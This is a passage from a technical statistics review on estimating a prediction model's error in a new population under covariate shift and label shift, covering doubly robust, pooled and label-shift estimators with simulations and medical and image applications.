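| Weighting | wrong | −2.9% |
| Conditional loss | right | 0.08% |
| Conditional loss | wrong | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust | both right | 0.01% |
| Doubly robust | only the source/target model wrong | 0.05% |
| Doubly robust | only the loss model wrong | −0.15% |
| Doubly robust | both wrong | −6.4% |
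| Doubly robust | flexible models for both | −1.1% |

Biases of 0.1 to 0.2 percent are within the noise of 1,000 repetitions, so the doubly robust estimator showed no detectable bias when at least one model was right. When both were wrong, it did worse than weighting with the same wrong model. The doubly robust estimator is therefore not always better than weighting, and investigators do not know whether either of their models is right.

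The 12% difference changes whether the model beats a forecast of 50% for everyone, which has a Brier loss of 0.25. The model looked better than that forecast in the source, where its average loss was 0.228, but its true loss in the target was about 0.26.

The lung cancer application used the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) as the source. The investigators took 25,825 participants who had CT scans, trained a logistic regression on half of them to predict a lung cancer diagnosis within six years, and kept the other half for testing. The target was the US population eligible for screening. To describe it, they used 189 participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) who met the trial's entry criteria. NHANES interviews people once, so it has no record of who later developed cancer.

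The trial and survey populations differed considerably. In the trial, 6% of participants had not finished high school, compared with 36% in the survey. Current smokers made up 48% of the trial and 62% of the survey, and people with a history of cancer made up 4% and 22%. NHANES samples some groups more heavily than others, so the investigators used its sampling weights in all three estimators and resampled the survey in clusters to get standard errors.

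| Estimator | Brier loss in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Conditional loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the average loss in the trial. Their agreement is some evidence that the nuisance models are adequate, but not that covariate shift holds, because all three assume it. If trial volunteers have a lower risk of cancer than other people with the same age, education and smoking history, all three estimates are wrong despite agreeing.

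Because nobody could check these figures against outcomes, Morrison and colleagues also split the trial data artificially into a source and a target, with a positive first scan as the outcome. The average loss in the artificial source was about 11% higher than the loss computed from the target labels, while the three corrected estimates were all within 1% of it. The result supports the estimators, but it doesn't test the covariate shift assumption, because the split was constructed to satisfy it.

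### When overlap is thin

The doubly robust estimator uses the same weights as plain weighting, so large weights can still make it very inaccurate. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (Yang, Thomas and Li, 2026) shows this for the related problem of estimating a treatment's average effect, where treated and untreated people correspond to the two populations. In the hardest of its simulations, which had 500 people and a true effect of 1, one person in ten was treated and the two groups had little overlap. Even with every nuisance model correctly specified, the root mean squared error was 2.31 for the doubly robust estimator, 2.00 for weighting and 0.51 for an outcome model alone.

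With poor overlap and 40% of people treated, the doubly robust estimator had an error of 2.11 when its weights were correct but its outcome model was wrong. That is about twice the error from using the correct weights alone (1.04) or the wrong outcome model alone (1.09). A wrong model extrapolates worst where it has little data, and those points have the largest weights.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking overlap first and, if it is poor, restricting the analysis to the people for whom it is adequate. In their hardest simulated setting, dropping people whose estimated chance of treatment was extreme cut the error from 2.31 to 0.25. However, the treatment had the same effect on everyone, so dropping people could not change the effect being estimated. A prediction model's loss varies with the inputs, so dropping people can change its average loss. In the two-group example, dropping the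 hard cases would give an error rate of 5% for a model that errs on 19% of the target.

Clipping is a gentler remedy that keeps every point and lowers any weight above a threshold to that threshold. The clipped weights are wrong, but in a doubly robust estimator the resulting bias is multiplied by the error in m̂. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, proves that ordinary 95% intervals can remain valid with clipped weights even when overlap is so weak that the efficiency bound is infinite. The threshold must rise as the sample grows, and Dorn gives a rule for choosing it before seeing the outcomes. In simulations with very weak overlap, the intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000.

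Dorn also reanalysed a study of right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring seriously ill patients. The standard rule drops anyone whose estimated chance of treatment is below 10% or above 90%, which removes 18% of the patients. Clipping kept all the patients, and the estimated increase in mortality went from 5.8 to 6.1 percentage points, with the standard error rising from 1.7 to 1.8.

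How well clipping works depends on how accurate m̂ is where overlap is thin. In the version of the example where hard cases make up 2% of the source, lowering their weight from 35 to 10 cuts the standard error from 6.8 points to 1.9, but adds a bias of half the error in m̂ for hard cases. If m̂ learns about hard cases only from the 20 or so in the sample, its estimate of their error rate is typically off by 10 points, so the bias is about 5 points and clipping gains little. Clipping helps when the loss changes smoothly with the inputs, because m̂ can then learn about rare cases from similar, more common ones. Dorn's proofs require this kind of smoothness.

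Overlap can also fade everywhere at once. Unlabelled records accumulate cheaply while the number of labels stays about the same, so the probability π(x) that a record has a label falls towards zero for every x. Testa and colleagues study this situation, with the whole pool of labelled and unlabelled records as the target. They show that the error of the doubly robust estimator shrinks with the square root of an effective sample size,

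(n₁ + n₀) / E[1/π(X)].

If the investigator chose at random which records to label, this equals n₁, however many unlabelled records there are. Otherwise it is smaller and equals the rule of thumb n₁/(1 + Var(w)), where the weights w match the labelled records to the pool. The rule therefore gives the rate at which the estimate improves, but not the exact variance, despite ignoring the loss, which Elvira and colleagues criticise.

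Testa and colleagues simulated 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points and estimated the mean of two outcomes. Their doubly robust intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. Intervals from an outcome model contained it slightly less often, those from weighting far less often, and those from the average of the labelled points alone almost never. Both nuisance models had the correct form in this simulation, which is the most favourable case.

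### Source labels that are themselves selective

Source labels are often incomplete as well. A hospital knows whether a patient had a raised level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust estimator to this case. They also assume that, among source patients with the same X, whether a doctor ordered the test is unrelated to what it would have shown, and that every kind of source patient has some chance of being tested.

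Their estimator has a third nuisance function, π(x), which is now the probability that a patient with input x is both in the source and tested. The residuals come only from tested source patients, and the weight is g(x)/π(x) instead of g(x)/(1 − g(x)). If doctors test one in ten of the hard source cases, each tested hard case represents ten, so its weight rises from 3.5 to 35. All three nuisance functions must converge faster than n^(−1/4).

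The ratio g(x)/π(x) is the odds that a patient belongs to the target rather than to the tested part of the source. Untested source patients contribute nothing to the influence function, so an investigator could discard them, call the tested patients the source, and use the estimator of Morrison and colleagues unchanged. In that case, comparing the target with all source patients while taking losses only from the tested ones would be a mistake. Modelling the two steps separately still has a practical advantage when the investigator knows more about how doctors order tests than about how the hospitals' patients differ.

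Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In a first experiment, they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, and gave older patients a higher risk and a lower chance of being tested. Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the error, and by more when testing depended more strongly on age. At one hospital, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest overall error.

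They then used real laboratory results. For BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, the uncorrected source error was well below the new estimate at two of the three hospitals. Tests that no doctor ordered have no results, so these data cannot show which figure was closer to the true error.

Further simulations violated the assumptions one at a time. All the estimators became increasingly biased when an unrecorded variable affected both testing and the outcome, and when the distribution of Y given X differed between the populations. Such an unrecorded variable is a realistic worry in intensive care, where a doctor may order a troponin test because the patient looks unwell in a way the database does not record.

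## Covariate shift when the target has a few labels

Suppose the new hospital waits for the outcomes of 50 of its own patients. The investigator could average the model's losses on those 50 and ignore the source, or weight the source labels as before and ignore the 50 outcomes. Either choice wastes data, because under covariate shift labels from both populations are equally informative about the conditional loss m(x).

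Averaging all the labels together does not work, however. In the example with easy and hard cases, the target error rate is 19%. With 1,000 source labels and 50 target labels, the average error rate over all 1,050 is 9.5%, because most of the labels come from the source, where easy cases dominate.

Qiu and colleagues (*Annals of Statistics*, 2024) worked out how to weight the pooled labels. Their estimator reaches the efficiency bound under covariate shift.

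### Spreading the weight of the target points

The average of the target losses gives every target point a weight of 1 and every source point a weight of 0. It estimates

r = E[1(A = 0) · ℓ(X, Y)] / ρ.

Under covariate shift, the label of a point with input x carries no information about where the point came from. Whatever the label, the point belongs to the target with probability g(x). Replacing the indicator 1(A = 0) with g(X) therefore leaves the expectation unchanged:

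r = E[g(X) · ℓ(X, Y)] / ρ.

The pooled data in the example contain 235 hard cases, 35 of them from the target, so g is 35/235 = 0.149 for a hard case. For hard cases, the plain average uses only the 35 target labels, each with a weight of 1, while the new formula uses all 235, each with a weight of 0.149. The total weight of hard cases is 35 either way, but their error rate now comes from 235 labels instead of 35. Similarly, each of the 815 easy cases gets a weight of 0.018, for a total of 15. The expected result is (35 × 25% + 15 × 5%)/50 = 19%.

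### The estimator step by step

In practice the investigator has to estimate g, and errors in ĝ would distort the result. The estimator therefore also uses a model m̂ of the conditional loss:

1. Split all the data, source and target together, at random into (say) five parts.
2. For each part, use the other four to fit a classifier ĝ(x), which predicts from the inputs whether a point belongs to the target, and a regression m̂(x), which predicts the loss. Both use points from both populations.
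3. On the remaining part, which contains N points, compute r̂ᵥ = (1/(ρ̂ᵥN)) Σ {ĝ(Xᵢ)[ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − m̂(Xᵢ)] + 1(Aᵢ = 0) m̂(Xᵢ)}, where ρ̂ᵥ is the target's share of the N points.
4. Average the five values of r̂ᵥ, weighting each by the size of its part.

Summing the term 1(A = 0) m̂(X) gives the total predicted loss of the target points. The term ĝ(X)[ℓ − m̂(X)] corrects those predictions with the residuals of all labelled points in both populations. Dividing by ρ̂ᵥN, the number of target points in the part, turns the sum into an average over the target.

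A target point contributes ĝℓ + (1 − ĝ)m̂, a weighted average of its actual loss ℓ and its predicted loss m̂. The weight ĝ is small where the source has many similar points, so the estimator relies mostly on the predicted loss, which the source labels have made accurate there. It relies mostly on the actual loss where the source has few similar points.

The influence function has the same two terms:

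D = (1/ρ) · [g(X)(ℓ(X, Y) − m(X)) + 1(A = 0)(m(X) − r)].

To get a standard error, the investigator plugs the estimates into D, averages D² over all n points, divides the average by n and takes the square root. As with the estimator that uses no target labels, the bias depends on the product of the errors in ĝ and m̂.

### Weights that cannot exceed 1

Without target labels, the weight of a source label is proportional to g/(1 − g), the odds of belonging to the target. Suppose 99 of every 100 points with a certain input come from the target. The one source label then represents all 99 target points, so a single unusual outcome can change the estimate a lot. The pooled estimator instead gives each of the 100 labels a weight of g = 0.99, and no weight can exceed 1 because g is a probability.

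If an input never occurs in the source, g equals 1 and the odds are infinite. In the pooled estimator, a target point with this input contributes ℓ − m̂ + m̂ = ℓ, its own loss, so the estimator uses only target labels where the source has none. Ulichney and Coston have to assume overlap because all their labels come from the source, but target labels make this assumption unnecessary. The efficiency result of Qiu and colleagues still requires g to stay above some positive number on inputs that occur in the target.

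The next table shows how the standard error of the estimated error rate, in percentage points, changes with the number of hard cases among the 1,000 source labels, assuming accurate nuisance functions. "Source labels only" means the estimator for a target without labels, applied to the inputs of the 50 target patients.

| Hard cases in the source | Source labels only | 50 target labels only | Both |
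|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 0 | no valid estimate | 5.5 | 5.3 |

When the source contains many hard cases, the 50 target labels add almost no precision to the estimate from the source labels. The target labels matter most when the source has few hard cases. With 20 hard cases in the source, the source labels alone give a worse estimate than the target labels alone, and combining them beats both. With no hard cases, the source labels can only improve the estimate for easy cases, which contribute little to the uncertainty.

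### How much the variance falls

Let v(x) be the variance of the loss given the input x. The variance of the pooled estimator is approximately

(1/n₀) · (E[g(X) v(X) | A = 0] + Var(m(X) | A = 0)).

The variance of the plain average of the target losses has the same formula without the factor g(X). Source labels therefore reduce only the part of the variance that comes from unpredictable outcomes. The other part comes from the mix of inputs that happened to be in the target sample, and source labels carry no information about it.

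Qiu and colleagues express the gain as the fraction of the plain average's variance that disappears:

E[g(X)(1 − g(X)) v(X)] / (E[g(X) v(X)] + E[g(X)(m(X) − r)²]).

The denominator is ρσ², where σ² is the variance of the loss in the target. In the example with 200 hard source cases, the fraction is 82%, so the standard error falls from 5.5 to 2.4 points.

The formula is simplest when g is the same for every input. Suppose g = 0.1, so there are nine source points for each target point, and X leaves 80% of the loss variance unexplained. The variance falls by 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, and √0.28 = 0.53, so the interval becomes 47% shorter. Getting the same precision from target labels alone would take 3.6 times as many target labels.

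Other values of g and of the unexplained share shorten the interval by these amounts:

| Source points per target point | 20% unexplained | 50% unexplained | 80% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (g = 0.5) | 5% | 13% | 23% |
| 9 (g = 0.1) | 9% | 26% | 47% |
| 99 (g = 0.01) | 10% | 29% | 54% |

Extra source data help little beyond about ten source points per target point. If 80% of the variance is unexplained, even an unlimited number of source labels shortens the interval by only 55%. The unexplained share matters much more than the amount of source data, and it depends on the model under test.

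Suppose Y = μ(X) + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the loss is squared error. If the model f equals μ, its errors are just noise, so X explains none of the variation in the loss. If f is off by 0.4 times a standard normal input, X leaves 98% of that variation unexplained. If f is off by 4 times that input, most of the loss comes from the model's own mistakes, and the unexplained share falls to 11%. Source labels therefore help most when the model is close to the best possible prediction.

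For a loss of 0 or 1, the unexplained share is often high even for a mediocre model. The variance given x is m(x)(1 − m(x)), which is substantial unless the model is almost always right or almost always wrong on inputs like x. In the example, the model errs five times as often on hard cases as on easy ones, but whether a case is hard or easy explains only 5% of the variance. The share can be low if the inputs determine the correct label. On clear photographs of animals, for instance, a good second model might predict almost exactly which images the first one gets wrong. The remaining uncertainty is then about which images occur in the target, and more source labels would not reduce it.

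A smaller variance also makes it easier to choose between two models by comparing their losses. This requires a new m̂ but not a new ĝ. If the true difference in loss equals one standard error of the plain average, the plain average picks the better model 84% of the time. The pooled estimator picks it 97% of the time if its variance for this difference is 72% lower. When the models agree on all the labelled target points, as the two HIV models did, source points on which they disagree can still give a usable interval.

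### When only the average loss is the same

A similar problem arises in clinical trials that have few control patients, when earlier studies include many patients who received the same standard treatment. If these historical patients are comparable to the trial's controls, using them cannot hurt precision in large samples. *Improving precision of cumulative incidence estimates in randomized controlled trials* (2025) proves that assuming comparable controls never raises the efficiency bound for the probability of an event by a given time. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls* (2026) proves a corresponding result for a treatment's average effect.

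In an earlier paper, *Improving efficiency of inference in clinical trials with external control data*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2020) relax the covariate shift assumption. They studied a small trial at one hospital that tested whether adding traditional Chinese medicine to the standard three drugs for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection, worked better than the drugs alone. Another hospital had records of patients who had all received only the standard drugs. Li and colleagues assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same average outcome in both hospitals, while covariate shift requires the whole distribution of outcomes to be the same.

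Under the weaker assumption, labels may be noisier in one population than in the other, and the noisier ones should count for less. Let q(x) be the variance of the loss given x in the target, divided by the variance in the source. Translated to the estimation of risk, the best weights are

- g/(g + (1 − g)q) for a target label
- gq/(g + (1 − g)q) for a source label.

If the noise variance is the same in both populations, q = 1 and both weights equal g. If it is four times as large in the source population, q = 0.25. With g = 0.1, a target label then gets a weight of 0.31 and a source label 0.08. The variance reduction in the earlier special case drops from 72% to 55%. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, q is always 1, because the expected loss determines the variance.

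A wrong estimate of q makes the estimator less precise but leaves it consistent. An investigator who is unsure about the noise can therefore use the weight g and accept a somewhat wider interval. Li and colleagues also show that, if the noise does not vary with the inputs, a given number of source points helps most when their inputs have the same distribution as the target's. An investigator with several candidate source datasets of similar size and quality should therefore prefer the one whose inputs are distributed most like the target's.

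### What the gain costs

The average of the target losses is a valid estimate without any linking assumption or nuisance function. The pooled estimator differs from it by a correction:

r̂ = (average target loss) + (1/(ρn)) Σ [ĝ(Xᵢ) − 1(Aᵢ = 0)] · [ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − m̂(Xᵢ)].

The correction cancels some of the noise in the average target loss. Under covariate shift, the correction's expected value is zero if either ĝ or m̂ is correct, but if both are wrong, the estimate is generally biased.

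Qiu and colleagues show that, under the usual descriptions of the data, no regular estimator keeps the gain without this risk. Under covariate shift, we can describe the distribution of the data by the distributions of X, of A given X, and of Y given X. Suppose a regular estimator's large-sample error remains an average of independent terms with mean zero even when the estimator uses arbitrarily wrong versions of the last two distributions. By Lemma 1 of the paper, its influence function must then be that of the plain average of target losses, so it cannot reach the efficiency bound. The result also holds if we instead use the distributions of A, of X given A, and of Y given X.

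The proof starts from the fact that every influence function under covariate shift equals that of the plain average plus a term of the form

[1(A = 0) − g(X)] · b(X, Y)/g(X),

where b has mean zero given X. All the information from the source enters through this term, and the term contains the true g. An estimator that works with any wrong version of g cannot have an influence function that depends on the true one, so b must be zero and the source information disappears.

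The lemma assumes nothing about the distribution beyond covariate shift, but an investigator sometimes knows more. For example, if records were assigned to the target data by a random draw, g is known, and the correction has mean zero however inaccurate m̂ is.

Otherwise the investigator depends on how well the two functions can be learned. Qiu and colleagues list methods whose errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) under suitable conditions. These include some neural networks, some random forests, and the highly adaptive lasso, a regression method that requires only that the function have finite total variation.

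Those rates are less reassuring when there are many inputs. With d inputs, the guarantee for the highly adaptive lasso implies that the ratio of bias to standard error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(4(d + 1))). With ten inputs, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 observations lowers this bound by only 10%. The actual ratio may be much smaller, but the theory alone does not show that an interval is reliable at a realistic sample size.

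A small target sample makes ĝ particularly uncertain, because a classifier can learn little about the target from 50 points. A good m̂ is then even more important.

### A simulation with five scenarios

Qiu and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with three independent, normally distributed inputs. The chance of belonging to the target varied with the inputs and was about 10% on average. They used total sample sizes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, which means roughly 50, 100 and 200 target labels, and repeated each experiment 200 times. The aim was to estimate the mean squared error of a fixed model. In four scenarios covariate shift held:

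| Scenario | Model under test | Noise in the outcome | Variance compared with the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the true regression function | standard deviation 5 | much smaller |
| B | a good linear approximation | standard deviation 1 | much smaller |
| C | far from the truth | standard deviation 1 | about the same |
| D | far from the truth | none | about the same |

These results match the variance formula. In scenario A, X explains none of the variation in the loss, so source labels remove as much of the variance as their number allows. In scenario D, X determines the loss completely, so v(x) = 0 and source labels don't reduce the variance. Scenario B is the most encouraging because its model is good but imperfect, as an investigator's model would usually be.

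Qiu and colleagues estimated g and m with Super Learner, which combines several regression methods and chooses their weights by cross-validation. They deliberately made one of the two functions wrong. In scenarios B and C, they removed gradient boosting, the only method in the combination that could represent interactions between inputs. In scenarios A and D, they used a fixed function that differed from the truth.

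In scenarios A to C, the estimates with one wrong function were similar to those with both right. In scenario D, where the wrong functions were furthest from the truth, the bias was larger, although the estimates still seemed to converge to the true value. Mild errors in one nuisance function may therefore do little harm. The evidence is limited because the simulation had only three inputs and measured the bias and spread of the estimates, but did not measure how often the intervals contained the true value.

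Another simulation estimated the difference in mean squared error between the models of scenarios B and C. The pooled estimator again had a smaller error than the plain average when both nuisance functions were correct, and sometimes when one was wrong.

Scenario E used the model from scenario B but violated covariate shift by making the outcome depend on the inputs through different functions in the source and target. The pooled estimator was substantially biased.

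The size of such a bias follows from the formula. Write m₀(x) and m₁(x) for the expected loss given x in the target and in the source. A regression on the pooled data learns a mixture of the two, so in large samples the pooled estimator is off by

E[(1 − g(X)) · (m₁(X) − m₀(X)) | A = 0].

The factor 1 − g also appears in the variance reduction, so the estimator is most sensitive to a false assumption when it reduces variance the most. Suppose that in the example with 200 hard cases in the source, the model errs on 20% of hard source cases instead of 25%, while its error rates in the target stay the same. The pooled estimate then centres on 16% instead of 19%, with a standard error of about 2 points. On average it is still closer to the truth than the plain average of 50 target losses, whose standard error is 5.5 points, but its 95% interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time.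 Collecting more source labels would narrow the interval and raise the bias from 3 points towards 3.5.

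## Label shift

Under label shift, as in the pneumonia outbreak, each class has the same distribution of inputs in both populations. The model therefore errs equally often on sick people in both, and equally often on healthy people. Let m(y) be the class loss, the model's expected loss on points with label y, and let p₀(y) and p₁(y) be the shares of the target and the source that have label y. The target risk is

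r = Σ p₀(y) · m(y), with the sum over the classes.

Source labels supply m(y) for every class that occurs in the source. Unless an outside study has measured p₀(y), the investigator has to estimate it from unlabeled target inputs.

### Class proportions from the flag rate

Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't. Half of the source population has the disease, so the error rate there is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

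In the target population the model flags 24% of people. If a share p of them has the disease, then

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24,

which gives p = 0.14/0.7 = 20%. The error rate in the target is therefore 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. (Under covariate shift, with the flag as the only input, the same data would give 16.5%.)

Counting the flags and concluding that 24% of people have the disease is circular. As Chow (2022) explains in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, accurate predictions for the target require knowing how the classes have shifted, which is what the investigator wants to find out. The equation avoids this problem because the rates of 80% and 10% do not depend on how common the disease is.

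With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a linear system. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source points with label j that the model assigns to class i. Let q be the list of shares that the model assigns to each class in the target. Under label shift,

C p₀ = q, so p₀ = C⁻¹ q.

Lipton and colleagues proposed this method for a black-box model. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but C must be invertible. With two classes, that means the model must flag sick and healthy people at different rates.

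Chow points out that two research communities have worked on this problem largely unaware of each other. One calls it quantification and wants the class proportions for their own sake, and the other wants to correct classifiers.

The system also requires that every class in the target occurs in the source. If some target patients have a new disease, the equation assigns them to the old classes without any warning. If the model flagged only 5% of 1,000 target patients, no mix of the two groups could plausibly explain that rate, so label shift would have to be false. A flag rate between 10% and 80% always gives a possible answer, so such a rate is not evidence that label shift holds.

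### How precise the answer is

With 1,000 target inputs, the flag rate has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/1000), or 1.35 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two flag rates, gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the share of people with the disease. The class losses, 20% and 10%, differ by 10 points, so the error rate changes by a tenth as much as this share and has a standard error of 0.2 points.

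That calculation treats the rates of 80% and 10% as known. If the investigator estimated them from 500 sick and 500 healthy source patients, the standard errors rise to 2.5 percentage points for the share and 1.0 for the error rate. The 95% interval for the error rate is then 12% plus or minus 2 points, about as narrow as the interval from 1,000 target labels.

Four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from estimating the error rate on healthy patients, who make up most of the target. Labelling more healthy source patients would reduce it more than collecting more target inputs.

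The method gives very imprecise estimates when the classifier barely separates the classes. Suppose the model flags 30% of sick people and 25% of healthy people. A target flag rate of 26% again implies that 20% have the disease, and the error rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25% = 34%. But the investigator now divides by the difference between the two groups' flag rates, which is 0.05 instead of 0.7. Even if those two rates are known exactly, the estimated disease share has a standard error of 28 points, and its confidence interval runs from below zero to 74%. The standard error of the error rate is 12.5 points, almost twice what 50 target labels would give.

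A better classifier can solve this. The equation holds for any function of the inputs, so the classifier that estimates the proportions doesn't have to be the model under test, and an investigator can use a strong classifier to help evaluate a weak model. Another remedy is to penalise solutions that differ from the source proportions, which stabilises the estimate but also biases it towards no shift.

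### Maximum likelihood

A flag throws away information, because it treats a patient with a predicted probability of 51% like one with 99%. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities themselves. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, trace the method to Saerens and colleagues, who in 2002 computed the answer with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Take the source proportions as a first guess of p₀(y).
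2. For each target input, multiply the model's probability of each class by the guessed p₀(y)/p₁(y), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target inputs to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the first example, 89% of flagged source patients and 18% of unflagged ones have the disease. The estimate of disease prevalence in the target starts at 50%, falls to 35%, 28%, 24% and 22% in successive steps, and settles at 20%. The linear system gives the same answer because the flag is the only information in this version of the example.

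The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that among source patients with a predicted probability of 70%, 70% have the disease. Neural networks often produce probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. If the model's probabilities were 99% and 1% instead of 89% and 18%, step 2 would hardly change them, and the guesses would settle at 23.5%. More target inputs would not correct this error.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities on source labels. Tian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of objects, with 4,000 source and 4,000 target images. With one calibration method, the median squared error of the maximum likelihood estimates of the weights w(y) = p₀(y)/p₁(y) fell from 0.0020 to about 0.0007. Other calibration methods gave different results, and an investigator without target labels can't easily tell which one to trust.

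### Choosing what to compare

Both methods compare something about the inputs in the two populations. For any function h,

E[w(Y) h(X) | A = 1] = E[h(X) | A = 0],

because weighting the source by w(Y) gives each class its target share. If h is the flag, this is the linear system again. Other choices of h also give valid estimates as long as they distinguish the classes, but the estimates differ in precision.

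ELSA, the method that Tian and colleagues propose, uses one function for each class i except the last, k:

hᵢ(x) = [P₁(i | x) − P₁(k | x)] / (E₁[w(Y)² | x]/(1 − ρ) + E₁[w(Y) | x]/ρ).

P₁ and E₁ denote probabilities and averages in the source. The numerator is large when x is much more typical of one class than of the other. The two terms in the denominator are the noise that points with input x add on the source and target sides, so noisy inputs count for less. Because h contains the unknown weights, the algorithm alternates between updating h and solving for w.

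The equation holds for any h, so ELSA needs no calibration. A miscalibrated P₁ makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in large samples. In the CIFAR-10 test, ELSA did about as well without calibration as maximum likelihood with the best calibration. With 5,000 source and 5,000 target images of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was 0.00088, compared with 0.00157 for a linear system with a penalty. On photographs of 100 kinds of objects, it had no advantage with 1,500 images (15 per class) but did better than the uncalibrated methods with more.

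The formula also shows that maximum likelihood wastes information when source labels are scarce. The first term of the denominator then dominates, and maximum likelihood leaves it out because it treats the model's source probabilities as exact. If target inputs are scarce instead, the second term dominates, and h is close to the function that maximum likelihood uses. Chow's estimator, SELSE, accounts for both kinds of noise. Chow proves that it has the smallest large-sample variance in a family that includes the linear system and maximum likelihood. In Chow's experiments, its advantage was largest when target inputs far outnumbered source points.

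Tian and colleagues prove less for ELSA. They show that its error shrinks like n^(−1/2) and is approximately normal in large samples, but they simplified the numerator of h to make it easy to compute and leave the search for the best h to future work.

When an investigator has several source populations, some may violate label shift. For example, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* that the same digit looks different in handwriting and in photographs of house numbers. Their method searches for class proportions that make a mixture of each source's classes resemble the target inputs. For each source, it then measures how much a candidate set of proportions improves on a rough initial estimate, and it drops sources where the improvement is unusual compared with the others. Before running the method, the investigator must set an upper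 limit on the share of sources that violate label shift.

### Estimating the risk in one step

An investigator who wants the risk doesn't have to treat the proportions as a separate problem. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate any average over the target directly. For the risk, their estimator is

r̂ = (1/n₀) Σ b̂(Xᵢ) + (1/n₁) Σ ŵ(Yᵢ) · (ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − b̂(Xᵢ)),

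with the first sum over the target points and the second over the source points. It looks like the doubly robust estimator for covariate shift, but the weights depend on the label, and b̂ has a different job. It does not predict the loss at x. Its average over each class must equal the class loss m(y).

In the example, b is 22.9% for flagged patients and 8.6% for the others. Its average is 0.8 × 22.9% + 0.2 × 8.6% = 20% among sick people and 0.1 × 22.9% + 0.9 × 8.6% = 10% among healthy people, which are the two class losses. Its average over the target population is 0.24 × 22.9% + 0.76 × 8.6% = 12%, which is the risk. This calculation does not require the share of people with the disease. The actual error rate among flagged target patients is 33%, so b would be a poor prediction of an individual's loss.

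For fixed b̂ and ŵ, the bias is again a product:

E[r̂] − r = E[(ŵ(Y) − w(Y)) · (m(Y) − b̄(Y)) | A = 1],

where b̄(y) is the average of b̂ over class y. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights are right or b̂ has the right class averages.

When the inputs contain more than a flag, many functions b have the right class averages. The one with the smallest variance depends on w, so Lee and colleagues start from any guess of w, which may be wrong, and use it to compute a consistent estimate ŵ. They then use ŵ to construct b̂ and r̂. Their earlier paper, *Doubly flexible estimation under label shift* (2025), used the guess itself, so its estimator was consistent but reached the efficiency bound only if the guess was right. The new estimator reaches the bound if ŵ is consistent and the model of Y given X in the source converges faster than n^(−1/4).

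Lee and colleagues applied the method to images from an underwater camera that photographs plankton. They used 421,238 labelled images from 2013 to estimate how many of 329,832 images from 2014, treated as unlabelled, showed plankton. All the methods gave estimates of about 39,150, but their 95% intervals differed widely in width. The new method's interval was 433 images wide, and their earlier method's was 662. Prediction-powered inference, which averages a model's predictions over unlabelled data and corrects them with labelled data, gave an interval 8,466 images wide. The comparison doesn't check whether the intervals contain the true count.

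### Continuous labels

If the label is a temperature or a length of stay, there is a weight for every possible value. The linear system becomes an integral equation:

∫ w(y) p₁(y | x) dy = p₀(x)/p₁(x), for every x.

The equation is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error on the right can lead to a huge error in w. Suppose the input is the label plus standard normal noise. If the target's label distribution has a ripple that repeats every two units, the noise shrinks it to 0.7% of its original height in the distribution of the inputs. Solving for w then requires magnifying the ripple by a factor of 140 to recover it, which magnifies the sampling error by the same factor. A weak classifier causes the same problem, and here it arises because labels as close as 10.0 and 10.1 degrees are hard to tell apart from the input.

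In *Learning under Target Shift*, Liu and Guo (2026) choose the w that best matches the weighted source inputs to the target inputs, with a penalty on the size of w in a space of smooth functions. The penalty makes the problem solvable. With n source points and n target inputs, the estimator's error shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι + 2)), where ι measures how smooth w is relative to what the inputs reveal about the label. If ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), and halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for class proportions.

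Liu and Guo show that this rate matches the best possible one under their assumptions. The result is purely theoretical, and the assumptions exclude weights with features that barely show up in the inputs, such as the ripple. They also work out how much extra labelled data is needed to train a regression model with estimated weights. If ι = 1, achieving the usual rate when training on n labelled points requires about n² further labelled points to estimate the weights.

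Estimating a risk can be much easier than estimating w, because the risk is an average and may not depend on the ripples. Take a model that always predicts 0 and has squared error loss, so that m(y) = y². If the input is again the label plus standard normal noise, the function b(x) = x² − 1 has average y² over inputs with label y, for every y. Its mean over the target inputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2). If the loss instead jumps from 0 to 1 when the label crosses a threshold, no function b has exactly the right averages, because the noise smooths out any jump.

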